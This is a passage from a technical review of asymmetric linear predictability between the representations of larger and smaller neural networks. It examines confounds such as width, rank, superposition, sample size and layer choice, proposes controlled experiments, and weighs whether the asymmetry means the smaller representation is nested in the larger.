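Training a map on the receiver's behaviour can also make large-to-small transfer work. *BridgeKV* (Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) trained nonlinear maps so that a smaller model, given a larger model's translated cache, would reproduce the larger model's next-token predictions. Across six model pairs and five datasets, this always outperformed fine-tuning the smaller model with the same number of trainable parameters, so the extra parameters alone can't explain the gain. It also closed up to 80% of the performance gap to the larger model. But training on predictions lets the map learn new computations, so the result doesn't show that the original caches were linearly related.

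### When a good fit fails

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found that a small-to-large map could fit well and still be useless. They mapped activations from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M, after scaling the target activations to unit length. The map reached an R² of about 0.88, and its predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the targets. They then inserted the mapped activations into the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

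| What Pythia 410M received at the chosen layer | Answers containing the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| Its own activations, untouched or reinserted | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus a small amount of the mapped activations | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations instead of its own | 0.3% |
| Mapped activations rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from other questions | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |

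Reinserting the model's own activations changed nothing, so the insertion procedure did not cause the failure. The mapped vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped. Mapped activations from the right question performed barely better than those from other questions. Adding a small amount had no clear effect, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

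The result covers one pair of models, one layer and one task on which the larger model already did badly. When Chen and colleagues stitched Pythia 70M into 160M, the loss rose, but the stitched model could still predict text. Their maps had to reproduce the length of each activation vector as well as its direction, and next-token loss averages over many easy predictions. Either difference could help explain why the two results differ.

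### Why small-to-large maps can work

A linear map from a smaller model can't recover more directions than that model has, yet some small-to-large transfers preserve most of the larger model's performance. One explanation is that the missing directions matter little for the task. The round trips support this for next-token prediction, where GPT-2 medium loses only 1.4% when its activations pass through the narrower space of GPT-2 small. Performance on GSM8K depends much more on what the map loses.

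Another explanation is that the receiving model's later layers compute features that the linear map could not supply. If the smaller model represents only X, for example, a later nonlinear layer of the larger model may be able to compute X² − 1 from it, although no linear map can. Stitching halfway through a model leaves many layers that could do this.

Loss and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. If repair is responsible, the larger model's activations should move back towards their normal values in the layers after the insertion. If the missing directions don't matter, the activations can stay abnormal while the output remains the same.

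## How much of the asymmetry comes from width, rank, depth and noise?

A large network can predict a small one better than the small one predicts it, even if both have learned the same things. Larger networks usually have wider layers and more of them, and their variance may spread over more directions. Any of these differences can produce an asymmetry without a difference in capability. The existing two-way comparisons of language models don't separate these causes. Theory, simulations and comparisons with brain recordings give some idea of how large each effect can be, and suggest controls.

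### Width

A wider source gives the regression more predictors and a higher maximum score. After whitening, the ratio of the scores for predicting each network from the other is exactly the ratio of their ranks.

Neuroscientists face part of this problem when they predict brain activity from language models. Larger models often predict better, which could reflect what they have learned or just their extra dimensions. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. The study tested predictions only from model to brain, so it addresses the effect of having more predictors, but not the limit on how well brain activity can predict the models.

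More parameters don't always make a better source. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), language models with about 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion did clearly worse. But noise in brain recordings limits any source's score, so this plateau may not appear when the target is another network.

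An untrained network of the same width controls for the number of predictors. If an untrained copy of the larger network predicts the trained smaller network almost as well as the trained copy does, training the larger network explains little of the large-to-small score. Yenugula ran an untrained control for the two Pythia models, but only with CKA, which is symmetric.

Training also changes how a network's variance is distributed across its principal components, so a gap between trained and untrained sources can come from this change or from a change in how well those components align with the target. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* separated the two effects for ResNet50, a convolutional vision network, as a predictor of recordings from a late visual area of the brain. It combined the variances of the trained network's principal components with the untrained network's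 alignment to the target, and vice versa, then calculated the prediction error for each combination. Errors were low whenever the alignment came from the trained network, regardless of which network the variances came from. Training had therefore helped mainly by improving the source's alignment with the target.

Another control reduces both networks to the same number of principal components. This equalises the number of predictors and the ceilings, but if a more capable network uses more directions because it represents more, the control removes that difference too. If the researcher also whitens the components, the two scores must be equal on the fitted inputs, whatever the networks have learned. Without whitening, the scores can differ only because the shared directions carry more of one network's variance than of the other's.

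Keeping the target fixed and changing the source is more informative. A researcher can predict the smaller network's representations from the larger network and then from a second training run of the smaller one, using the same number of components each time. Any difference in score must then come from the sources.

### Rank

Two networks of equal width can also predict each other unequally if one's representation has more independent directions. Braun and colleagues studied this in two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix to get the hidden layer and by a second to get the output. Many pairs of matrices give the same output, and the hidden layer can carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need if the second matrix cancels them.

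Braun and colleagues call a solution task-specific if the training data fully determine how similar the hidden layer makes any two inputs. In their simulation, these were solutions that minimised either the size of both weight matrices or the size of the hidden activations and output weights. Other solutions were task-agnostic and also passed irrelevant parts of the input to the hidden layer. Each network had 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, and learned 4 random items. A task-specific hidden layer therefore had only 2 independent directions, while a task-agnostic one could have 4.

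The researchers took 10 random walks of 100 steps through each set of solutions, fitting ridge regressions between the hidden layers at every step. When the networks computed the same function, R² was high if the source network was task-agnostic or if both solutions were the same type. It was lowest when a task-specific network predicted a task-agnostic one. When the networks computed different functions, task-agnostic sources again gave the highest scores. R² depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function.

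Part of this result comes from the small number of items. A source with 4 independent directions can fit any target perfectly on 4 items if there is no penalty, and the scores measure the fit on those same items, so high scores are unsurprising even between networks with different functions. The limit on prediction the other way doesn't depend on the number of items, because 2 independent directions can never reproduce 4.

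Braun and colleagues also describe ways to enlarge nonlinear networks without changing their output, such as adding hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. They used these networks to study robustness, not linear prediction, but the construction implies an asymmetry in linear predictability. The enlarged network predicts the original perfectly because it contains all the original units, while the original generally can't predict the added units. The original is therefore strictly nested in the enlarged network, although the two are equally capable.

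Duplicating every hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights also preserves the output. This doubles the width but adds no new direction, so a linear map can predict each network's hidden activations perfectly from the other's.

Training choices can also affect rank. In the linear networks, only task-specific solutions minimised the expected error under random weight noise, though other solutions could also generalise well. Penalties on large weights favour task-specific solutions, so two networks with the same width and accuracy could show an asymmetry because one was trained with a stronger penalty.

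Evidence on rank in large models is mixed. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of each layer's variance. Across a model's layers, this count correlated at 0.86 to 0.96 with how well the layer predicted one person's brain activity. The participation ratio, another measure of dimensionality, gave less consistent results, especially for Pythia 6.9B. Because these are correlations across layers, the layers with more dimensions may predict better because they also represent more relevant content.

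Researchers can control for rank by publishing the variance of every principal component alongside the two scores and comparing each score with its ceiling. They can also remove the larger network's extra directions and measure how much its performance drops. If performance doesn't drop, those directions resemble the added units in the example above.

### Superposition

So far, a low small-to-large score has meant that the smaller network lacks some of the larger one's directions. It may still represent all the same features through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because only a few features are active for any one input. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions overlap.

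Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive what linear regression measures in this case. Let Z be a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature, and let L = ZP_L and S = ZP_S be the activations of the two networks. The matrices P_L and P_S describe how each network packs the features into its units. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with many inputs the score is

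R²(L→S) = 1 − ‖P_S − P_L B‖² / ‖P_S‖², where B = (P_LᵀP_L)⁻¹P_LᵀP_S.

When two networks represent the same n features, R² depends only on how they pack those features. If they pack them in random, unrelated ways, the source network's units span a random subspace of the feature space. On average, this subspace captures a share of the target's variance equal to the source's width divided by n. With 10,000 features, R² is about 0.20 when a network of width 2,048 predicts one of width 1,024, and about 0.10 in the other direction.

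Both networks contain every feature, yet both scores are low and one is twice the other. A nonlinear method could still recover the features if few enough were active at once. Liu and colleagues use a rule of thumb by which recovering 20 active features out of 10,000 takes about 20 × ln(10,000/20), or 124, dimensions. Both networks are far wider than that, although the true threshold may differ by a constant factor.

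Packing can reverse the order of similarity, so that networks sharing fewer features have a higher R². Suppose each network represents 1,000 features. If the two networks' features are identical and the source has 100 units, random packing gives an R² of about 0.10. If they share only 700 features but the source has 300 units, R² is about 0.21. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations with CKA.

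Random packing doesn't fit the available results for language models. Under its assumptions, the large-to-small score of 0.844 between Pythia 1.4B and 410M would require only about 2,400 features in total. More plausibly, the two models pack features in similar ways because they learned from the same data, or a small number of features carries most of the variance. Liu and colleagues note that the random case doesn't cover networks with related packing. Superposition may still account for part of the unexplained variance.

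The corresponding control is to compare recovered features instead of activations. Liu and colleagues first did this on simulated data with known features. Autoencoders trained on the true features recovered them well enough to raise R² to nearly 1, as long as the networks were wide enough. Autoencoders trained only on the activations recovered most of the lost similarity.

They then compared layers of the vision models DINO and CLIP. In most pairs, one model's autoencoder features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they had trained these autoencoders to reconstruct both models' activations from either model's features. The features also came from a nonlinear step, and there were twice as many features as units. The features should therefore predict better even without superposition.

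An asymmetry test would require separately trained autoencoders with equal numbers of features. Otherwise, a difference in dictionary size could itself produce an asymmetry, as it may have in Joh and Yu's comparison.

### Sample size and the ridge penalty

Fitting on too few inputs lowers the wider source's score more, which can hide an asymmetry or reverse it. If the activations are Gaussian, unpenalised regression fitted on p inputs from a source with d independent directions multiplies the unexplained variance on new inputs by about p/(p − d). In the next table, a larger network with 2,048 directions and a smaller one with 1,024 have R² scores of 0.85 and 0.80 as sources with unlimited data.

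| Inputs used for fitting | Large-to-small R² | Small-to-large R² |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 16,000 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 0.85 | 0.80 |

With 4,000 inputs, the smaller network looks like the better predictor. Yenugula fitted the map from Pythia 1.4B on 8,000 inputs. A ridge penalty reduces the error from limited data but doesn't remove it, so the score of 0.844 might rise with more inputs.

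Real activations have very unequal variances. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* gives a formula for ridge regression in this case. Let λᵢ be proportional to the source's variance along its i-th principal component, and Wᵢ the share of the target's variance that lines up with that component. The expected share of variance left unexplained is

E(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ · κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²].

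Here κ is an effective penalty that combines the chosen ridge penalty with the effect of directions that the sample is too small to fit, and γ corrects for overfitting. A component starts to help once pλᵢ is large compared with κ. The formula closely matched the measured errors for 516 layers from 32 vision networks, with R² = 0.97 for two brain areas and 0.9 for two others.

A regression fitted to a small sample therefore makes little use of the source network's low-variance components. If the features that a larger network shares with a smaller one lie in those components, the large-to-small score will keep rising long after the small-to-large score has levelled off. Researchers can check this by repeating both regressions on more and more inputs until neither score changes.

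The same ridge penalty can also affect the two directions differently, because the sources differ in width and scale. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used nested cross-validation to choose the penalty for regressions between vision networks. An inner loop compared five penalties from 0.01 to 100, and an outer loop scored the chosen map on images that had not been used to fit it or to choose the penalty. A two-way comparison should do this separately for each direction.

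Limited data cause a different problem for symmetric measures, which can rise with width even when the networks are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) tested the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. They used 1,024 pairs of images and texts, and models whose widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times that number. They estimated chance scores by repeatedly shuffling which text belonged to which image and recomputing the similarity. They then rescaled the real score so that 0 meant it was no better than a high score from the shuffled pairs and 1 still meant perfect similarity.

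This correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for a measure of shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Much of the apparent trend in CKA and Procrustes distance therefore came from model size, including the effect of selecting the best layers.

Held-out R² doesn't need the same correction for width, because a map fitted to shuffled data scores about 0 or below on new inputs. Shuffling can't replace the untrained control, because it removes all correspondence between the two networks' responses, while an untrained network still responds to the same inputs.

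### Noise and redundant units

A trained network normally gives the same activations whenever it receives the same input, so its activations don't have the measurement noise found in brain recordings. But some of the variation in its units depends on the random starting weights, and a training run with different starting weights won't reproduce it. This variation acts as noise when networks are compared.

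A wide network can average out such noise if many of its units repeat the same feature, as *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* found in image classifiers. Suppose both networks represent a single feature a with variance 1. The smaller has one unit, equal to a plus independent noise of variance 1. The larger has ten such units, each with its own noise. The larger network's ten units together predict the smaller network's unit with an R² of 0.45, while the smaller network's unit predicts each of the ten with an R² of 0.25.

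This asymmetry appears even though a is the only feature in either network. Reducing the larger network to its leading principal component, which averages the ten units, removes the asymmetry. R² is then 0.45 in both directions, because linear regression between two single variables always gives the same R² either way.

Comparing training runs helps show how much of a network's activations is reproducible. Han and colleagues compared six vision architectures as predictors of a target network. One candidate had the same architecture as the target but, with one exception, different starting weights. The score was the median correlation between predicted and actual activations across 3,000 target units.

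The matching architecture was the best predictor for most target layers, but a different architecture did better for several layers of three architectures. A second run of the same network is therefore a useful reference, but it doesn't set an upper limit on predictability. A larger network could predict a small one better than another run of the small one does because it is less noisy, as well as because it has additional features. Han and colleagues did not test whether swapping source and target changed the scores.

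### Mismatched layers

Late layers predict earlier ones better than the reverse, so a larger network can have an advantage in predicting a smaller one if its chosen layer is at a later stage of processing, even when both layers are at the same relative depth.

Another problem is that picking the best source layer for each target layer favours deeper networks as sources, because they offer more candidates. A 48-layer network, for example, offers twice as many as a 24-layer one. Gröger and colleagues used unrelated random data in place of layers and found that the highest CKA score between two such networks rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

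The correction applies the same shuffle to all layers, finds the highest score again, and repeats this to estimate how high the maximum would be by chance. Correcting each pair of layers first and then taking the maximum doesn't fully solve the problem. The method would work for regression if each direction of prediction had its own chance distribution.

To show the asymmetry, it is better to publish the scores in both directions for every pair of layers. An advantage for the larger network is most convincing when its layer comes earlier than the smaller network's, because the depth effect then favors the smaller network. Acevedo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Information Imbalance. The 410M and 1.4B Pythia models would suit a regression version because both have 24 layers.

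### Outlying units

When a large transformer is the target, a few outlier units with very high variance can dominate R², which can hide an asymmetry or create one. Suppose the larger network has 2,048 units, and three of them have a standard deviation 20 times that of the others, so that those three account for 37% of the total variance. If a smaller network predicts half the variance of each ordinary unit, the small-to-large score is 0.68 if it also predicts the three outliers perfectly and 0.32 if it can't predict them at all.

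Only variation across inputs matters here, because centring removes any constant value. Averaging R² over equally weighted units gives about 0.50 in both versions of the example. Researchers can also leave out the few units with the largest variance and check whether the asymmetry reverses.

### An experiment to isolate capability

The cleanest test would compare strong and weak networks with the same architecture, width and depth. For example, a researcher could train ten 24-layer transformers of width 1,024 from different random starting weights, five on a large collection of text and five on a tenth of it, with the same weight penalty for all ten. The test inputs would come from texts that none of the networks had seen.

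This gives 25 strong–weak pairs, 10 strong–strong pairs and 10 weak–weak pairs. For every pair, the researcher would match layers by index and fit ridge regressions in both directions, choosing the penalty for each regression separately. With 50,000 inputs, even unpenalised regression would inflate the unexplained variance by only about 2%.

Pairs of equally strong networks should show no asymmetry on average, because the order of the networks in each pair is arbitrary. The asymmetry in individual pairs shows how much arises by chance between training runs. If strong networks predict weak ones better than the reverse, and the gap is clearly larger than this chance variation, width and depth can't be the reason. Each network appears in many pairs, so the uncertainty estimate has to treat networks, rather than pairs, as independent.

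Another useful comparison keeps the target fixed and varies the source. If the strong networks contain what the weak ones represent, they should predict a weak network about as well as another weak network does. If they predict it much worse, that is evidence against nesting, even if the weak networks predict the strong ones worse still.

Each comparison needs raw, equally weighted and whitened scores. With the same number of whitened components in both networks, the scores for predicting each network from the other should agree up to sampling error, which checks the procedure. If an asymmetry remains after whitening all the components, the strong networks have more independent directions. Since all the networks have the same width, this difference must come from training. Removing the extra directions from the strong networks would show whether those directions contribute to performance.

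A second experiment would vary width while keeping capability constant, by stopping the training of wide networks when their loss matches that of fully trained narrow ones. Any asymmetry between these networks would show how much width contributes without better performance. Comparing untrained copies of both would show how much of the asymmetry exists before learning.

Existing studies have carried out several parts of this design separately.

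| Part of the design | Closest existing work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression in both directions | Sadeghi and Becker, with language models of similar size; Joh and Yu, with autoencoders | Language models that differ clearly in capability |
| Equal width, different solutions | Braun and colleagues, with small linear networks | Larger nonlinear networks and held-out inputs |
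| Different training runs as a reference | Han and colleagues, with vision networks | A comparison of the two directions |
| Untrained networks | Yenugula, with CKA; *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, with brain recordings as the target | Regression between two networks in both directions |
| Whitened and raw scores | Kutluozen and colleagues, with known factors as the source | The same comparison with a network as the source |
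| Correction for layer search | Gröger and colleagues, with symmetric measures | Separate corrections for each direction of regression |

A version that takes less compute could use checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, which are copies of the model saved during training. An early and a late checkpoint have the same width and depth but differ in capability. They also share their starting weights, which probably makes them easier to predict from each other than two separately trained models.

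## Does the asymmetry mean that the smaller representation is nested in the larger?

The asymmetry alone doesn't show that the smaller representation is nested in the larger. Nesting usually makes large-to-small prediction easier than small-to-large, but so can a partial overlap, as in the earlier pair (a, b, c, d) and (a, e). To show nesting, researchers would also need to find that the larger network predicts the smaller one about as well as any source could, that the remaining errors are only noise, and that the same map works on new kinds of input. The available comparisons of large and small language models don't cover all three.

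Researchers also interpret the asymmetry in opposite ways. Several theories hold that networks trained on similar problems come to share features, which would make nesting plausible. However, neuroscientists who found the same kind of asymmetry between vision networks and monkey brains concluded that the two are mismatched.

### What nesting requires beyond a gap

The large-to-small score can be below 1 even when the smaller representation is nested in the larger, because no other network can predict the part of the smaller network's activations that comes from its random starting weights. The score for predicting the smaller network from a second training run of it is a more realistic reference than 1, but this reference is too low because the second run has noise of its own.

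In the earlier example of units that carry one feature and equally strong noise, a single unit predicts another with an R² of 0.25. Pooling units from m other runs gives a score of 0.5 × m/(m + 1), which approaches 0.5 as m grows, the share of the variance that isn't noise. The large-to-small score should come close to this limit.

Yenugula's score of 0.844 for predicting Pythia 410M from Pythia 1.4B has no such reference. If pooled runs of the 410M model scored close to 0.85, then 0.844 would be strong evidence for nesting. If they scored close to 0.98, the larger model would be missing something that small models share.

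The large-to-small score can be near the limit even if the larger network lacks a low-variance feature of the smaller one, so a researcher also needs to test the residual. If the smaller representation is nested in the larger, the residual is noise from one training run and shouldn't resemble the residual from another. To check this, a researcher can predict two training runs of the smaller network from the larger network, then try to predict one residual from the other on new inputs. In the earlier example, the larger network lacks e, which carries 1% of the smaller network's variance. The large-to-small scores are 0.99, but both residuals consist of e and predict each other perfectly. When residuals share a feature like this, a nonlinear map from the larger network to the residual can help show whether the larger network lacks the feature or holds it in a form that weighted sums can't extract.

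The size of a residual is a poor guide to its importance. A language model's unembedding is the matrix that turns its final hidden state into a score for every token. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final hidden state of ten language models along the 5% of directions that this matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

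This is because a few probable tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" in a sentence about pouring milk, can differ along these directions even though most of the vocabulary doesn't. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu did not test maps between networks, but a residual in these directions could change a model's output while barely affecting R².

Nesting also requires one map to work on every kind of input, because S = LB has the same B throughout. A map can score well on ordinary text because of a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. Suppose the smaller network represents only feature e, the larger one represents only feature a, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9 in ordinary text. The large-to-small R² is then 0.81. On texts where a and e are uncorrelated, the same map has an R² of −0.81, which is much worse than predicting the mean.

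A drop on new text doesn't rule out nesting, because the new inputs may vary along directions that hardly varied in the original text, where the fit couldn't determine the map. Refitting on a mixture of both kinds of text helps separate the two explanations. In a nested pair, one map can predict well on both kinds. In the example with a and e, an equal mixture gives an R² of only about 0.20.

### How agreement depends on the text

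In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) tested how the choice of text affects agreement between the representations of 16 language models. They averaged the token vectors from each model's second-to-last layer and mainly used RSA, the symmetric measure that correlates the distances between inputs in two networks.

RSA averaged 0.48 across a varied set of sentences. It was about the same within groups of sentences that shared a meaning (0.50), a task (0.52) or a context (0.46), and slightly lower when sentences described the same relationship between different people or things (0.44). It fell to 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. Linear predictivity was also lowest for this last group.

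Wu and Khosla then altered sentences while keeping most of their words. They compared one model's distances between original sentences with another model's distances between original and altered ones. Agreement fell most when the alteration changed logical scope, the part of a sentence that a word such as "not" or "every" applies to. Changes to hierarchical structure, who did what to whom, or the order of a discourse had less effect. Agreement also fell for lists of words without sentence structure and for grammatical sentences made of nonsense words.

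They also fitted linear maps on original sentences and applied them without refitting to altered ones, as a test of nesting requires. But an alteration that changes the meaning for only one of the two models should reduce agreement even in a nested pair. A direct test would give both models the same new sentences and compare the two directions of prediction separately for models of different sizes.

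The models' representations were much more similar in their broad arrangement of sentences than in their fine distinctions between similar sentences. On web text, the RSA score over all pairs of sentences was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.31 when Wu and Khosla kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 20% in either model, and to about 0.10 when they kept only the nearest 0.5%.

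Some of this drop could be statistical, because distances within a small neighbourhood are similar and small errors can reorder them. Nesting could also contribute, since extra features in a larger model change which sentences are closest. But the result is also consistent with a mismatch in fine distinctions, which might not show up in a single R² if those distinctions carry little variance.

### Do networks converge as they grow?

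The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks scale, even when some are trained on images and others on text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. If small networks partly approach that model, larger ones might contain their features.

However, large networks can converge on the same representation without containing those of smaller networks. If every small network represents (a, e) and every large one represents (a, b, c), the large networks agree with each other, but none contains e. Nesting is also possible without convergence. For example, (a, b) is nested in both (a, b, c) and (a, b, d), although the two larger representations differ.

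The evidence for convergence is also narrower than it first appeared. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for model size weakened the trend in CKA and Procrustes distance but not in shared neighbours. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" revision, in which networks converge on which inputs are near one another but not on the distances between them. The neighbour measure is less sensitive to width because its chance level depends only on the numbers of neighbours and inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks of any width share about 1% of their neighbours.

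This revision doesn't contradict the weak local agreement that Wu and Khosla found, because local agreement can be low and still increase with capability. Wu and Khosla compared near and distant inputs within the same pairs of models, while Gröger and colleagues examined how agreement changes with capability.

Agreement on neighbours is also an imperfect sign of nesting, because it falls if the larger network adds many features that vary substantially. Increasing agreement therefore fits nesting best when the added features vary little or mostly preserve the smaller network's groupings.

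*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, a 2026 test of the Platonic hypothesis in astronomy, also gives little support to a simple effect of scale. The relationship between the models' geometry and physics did not grow systematically stronger with parameter count.

### What hard tasks force networks to share

A more mathematical argument for shared features is that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, so any two that do are more likely to be alike. Cao and Yamins proposed this idea informally in 2024 and called it "contravariance". *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves versions of it for networks built from affine maps and simple nonlinear steps.

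They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map turns one network's activations exactly into the other's without losing any directions. In strongly aligned layers, individual units also match, apart from rescaling. Their first theorem assumes, among other things, that two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers. Every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity matters for the task then has a matching unit in the other network. For example, if solving the task requires at least 80 such units in that layer, and one network has 100 units there, at least 80 of them have a match.

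The proof is easiest to follow for ReLU, a nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero. A unit that is active for some inputs and inactive for others creates a bend in the next layer's activations, and an affine map that loses no directions can't remove this bend. So the next layers can also align only if the two networks have bends in the same places.

A second group of theorems assumes only that two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer. If both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task, the alignment extends to all earlier layers. The result requires minimality, since the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, not all of them minimal, computed the same function with very different hidden layers.

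These results make a shared core plausible, but they don't predict the asymmetry. A map that loses no directions can be inverted to recover the first network's activations from the second's, so exact weak alignment means R² is 1 both ways. The theorems have weaker versions for approximate alignment, but large and small language models don't solve the same task equally well in the first place.

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the minimum number of units with a relevant nonlinearity that a layer needs to reach a given loss. Reaching a lower loss can't require fewer units, but the units that reach it don't have to include those that were enough for a higher loss. A small network might use the number of digits in an arithmetic answer to judge whether it is plausible, while a larger one calculates the answer and doesn't need the shortcut. The larger network would then perform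 better without containing the smaller network's representation.

### Features that recur in larger autoencoders

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, describe a more specific form of nesting. They assume that each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few "atomic" features from a long, fixed list. Under further assumptions about the data, they prove that a sparse autoencoder too small for the whole list will approximately recover the most common features. A larger one should recover the same features plus some rarer ones.

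One test of nesting used autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on the activations of two models that represent texts as vectors. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with about 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes, so nesting was incomplete even between autoencoders trained on the same model.

The theory also predicts that autoencoders trained on different collections of text will share features that are common in both collections. Between pairs of collections, 26–59% of the features matched. Principal components mostly had no matches, and at most 15% matched. In linear predictivity, R² weights a target's principal components by their variance. Two studies could therefore find different scores for the same models because their texts change these components, even if the underlying features stay the same.

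Peng and colleagues argue for a third prediction, that a broad feature which splits into narrower ones in a larger autoencoder should return once an autoencoder is large enough to represent both levels. On hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the autoencoders with about 65,000 or 131,000 features recovered each level best. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned, so comparing only two sizes could make a temporary loss look permanent.

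All of this concerns the size of the autoencoder, not the language model. To apply the theory to language models, we would have to assume that small models learn the most common features and that larger models keep them. The features a small model lacks would then mostly be rare ones. A rare feature adds little variance on ordinary text but can add much more on text about its subject. If these assumptions hold, the small-to-large score should fall on specialised text, while the large-to-small score stays near its limit.

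### Networks that predict neurons better than neurons predict them

The strongest case for a mismatch comes from vision research. Neuroscientists usually measure how well a network's units predict neurons, which they call forward predictivity. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also measures how well neurons predict the network's units, using neurons from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects.

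York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the researchers used 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, on varied backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. An earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques.

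Networks with high forward predictivity explained about 50% of the neurons' variance, but many of these networks contained units that the neurons could not predict. Prediction between monkeys was symmetric. Muzellec and Kar interpret the asymmetry between networks and neurons as a real mismatch, because if a network represented images as the brain does, prediction between them should be as symmetric as prediction between two brains.

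They distinguish common units, which the neurons predict well, from unique units, which they don't. The common units also relate more closely to behaviour, and their match with neurons generalises across species. These findings suggest, more strongly than the gap alone does, that the unpredicted part of the network differs in kind from the part the brain shares, at least in its relevance to primate behaviour.

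The symmetry between monkeys is less decisive. Recordings sample only a small part of the brain area, and samples of similar size from two monkeys should predict each other about equally well. Suppose the brain and a network both represent the same 1,000 independent features with equal variance. Each recorded neuron responds to a random mixture of these features, and researchers record 150 neurons from each monkey. The network's 1,000 units can then predict every neuron perfectly, while the neurons explain only 15% of the variance of the units. Each monkey's neurons also explain 15% of the variance of the other's, so prediction between the monkeys is symmetric even though the network has no features that the brain lacks.

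In this example, however, the neurons predict the network's units as well as they predict another monkey's neurons. If they predict the other monkey's neurons much better than the network's units, a limited sample alone can't explain the low reverse score. So how well one monkey's neurons predict another's is more informative than whether the prediction is equally good in both directions. Muzellec and Kar also report that the number of feature dimensions, the training objective and robustness to adversarial images (images altered to fool a network) influence reverse predictivity.

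In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tested whether training could reduce the asymmetry. They trained vision networks, without labels, to match differently altered copies of the same image, and added a penalty that made the variances of one layer's principal components fall more steeply. They fitted ridge regressions in both directions between this layer and 168 recording sites, using 3,200 images and correcting for the reliability of the recordings.

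Reverse predictivity rose from 12% in the ordinary network to 29% in the networks with the steepest fall in variance. A combined score, the harmonic mean of the two directions, rose from about 20% to 31%. The combined scores imply that forward predictivity fell from roughly 45% or more to about 33%, though Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss as modest. The gap between the two directions therefore narrowed partly because the networks became worse at predicting neurons.

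For the 20% of units that the neurons predicted best, the reverse score rose to 45% in the networks with the steepest fall, while the forward score fell to 37%. The asymmetry changed direction, but the researchers had selected these units for their high reverse scores.

The penalty also reduced the layer's effective dimension, which generally raises the principal-component ceiling on the reverse score. The change in reverse predictivity therefore doesn't show whether training removed features that the brain lacks or only reduced their variance.

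### Why the same gap supports opposite readings

Between networks and neurons, as between large and small networks, the representation with more units predicts the other better than the other predicts it. Researchers may disagree about whether the part of the larger representation that the smaller one doesn't predict is extra detail or something unrelated to the smaller one, and regression scores can't settle the question.

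Suppose the smaller network has one unit, q, equal to 1 for questions and −1 for statements, with equal numbers of each. The larger network has q and a second unit, c. In one version, c separates two types of question, with a value of √2 for one type, −√2 for the other, and 0 for statements. In another, c is 1 or −1 regardless of whether the sentence is a question. Both versions of c have variance 1 and no correlation with q. The large-to-small R² is 1 and the small-to-large R² is 0.5 in both versions.

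In the first version, c refines a distinction that the smaller network already makes, while in the second it adds an unrelated one. The smaller representation is nested in the larger one in both versions, because the larger one includes q. The larger representation can therefore contain the smaller one even if the rest of it is unrelated to anything the smaller network represents.

One way to detect this kind of refinement is to predict the squared residual. In the first version, c² equals 1 + q, so the smaller network can predict when c varies, but not which value it takes. In the second, c² is always 1, so q gives no information about it. This test suits the hierarchies in Peng and colleagues' theory, where a narrow feature is active only when a broader one is. It would miss refinements that apply equally to every input, and an overall increase in the length of activation vectors could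 produce a false positive.

Whether a remainder is useful depends on the standard of comparison. A larger language model usually predicts text better than a smaller one, which suggests that its extra features help. Neuroscientists instead use the brain as the standard. They would count a feature with no counterpart in the monkey brain as a mismatch, even if it improved a network's object recognition.

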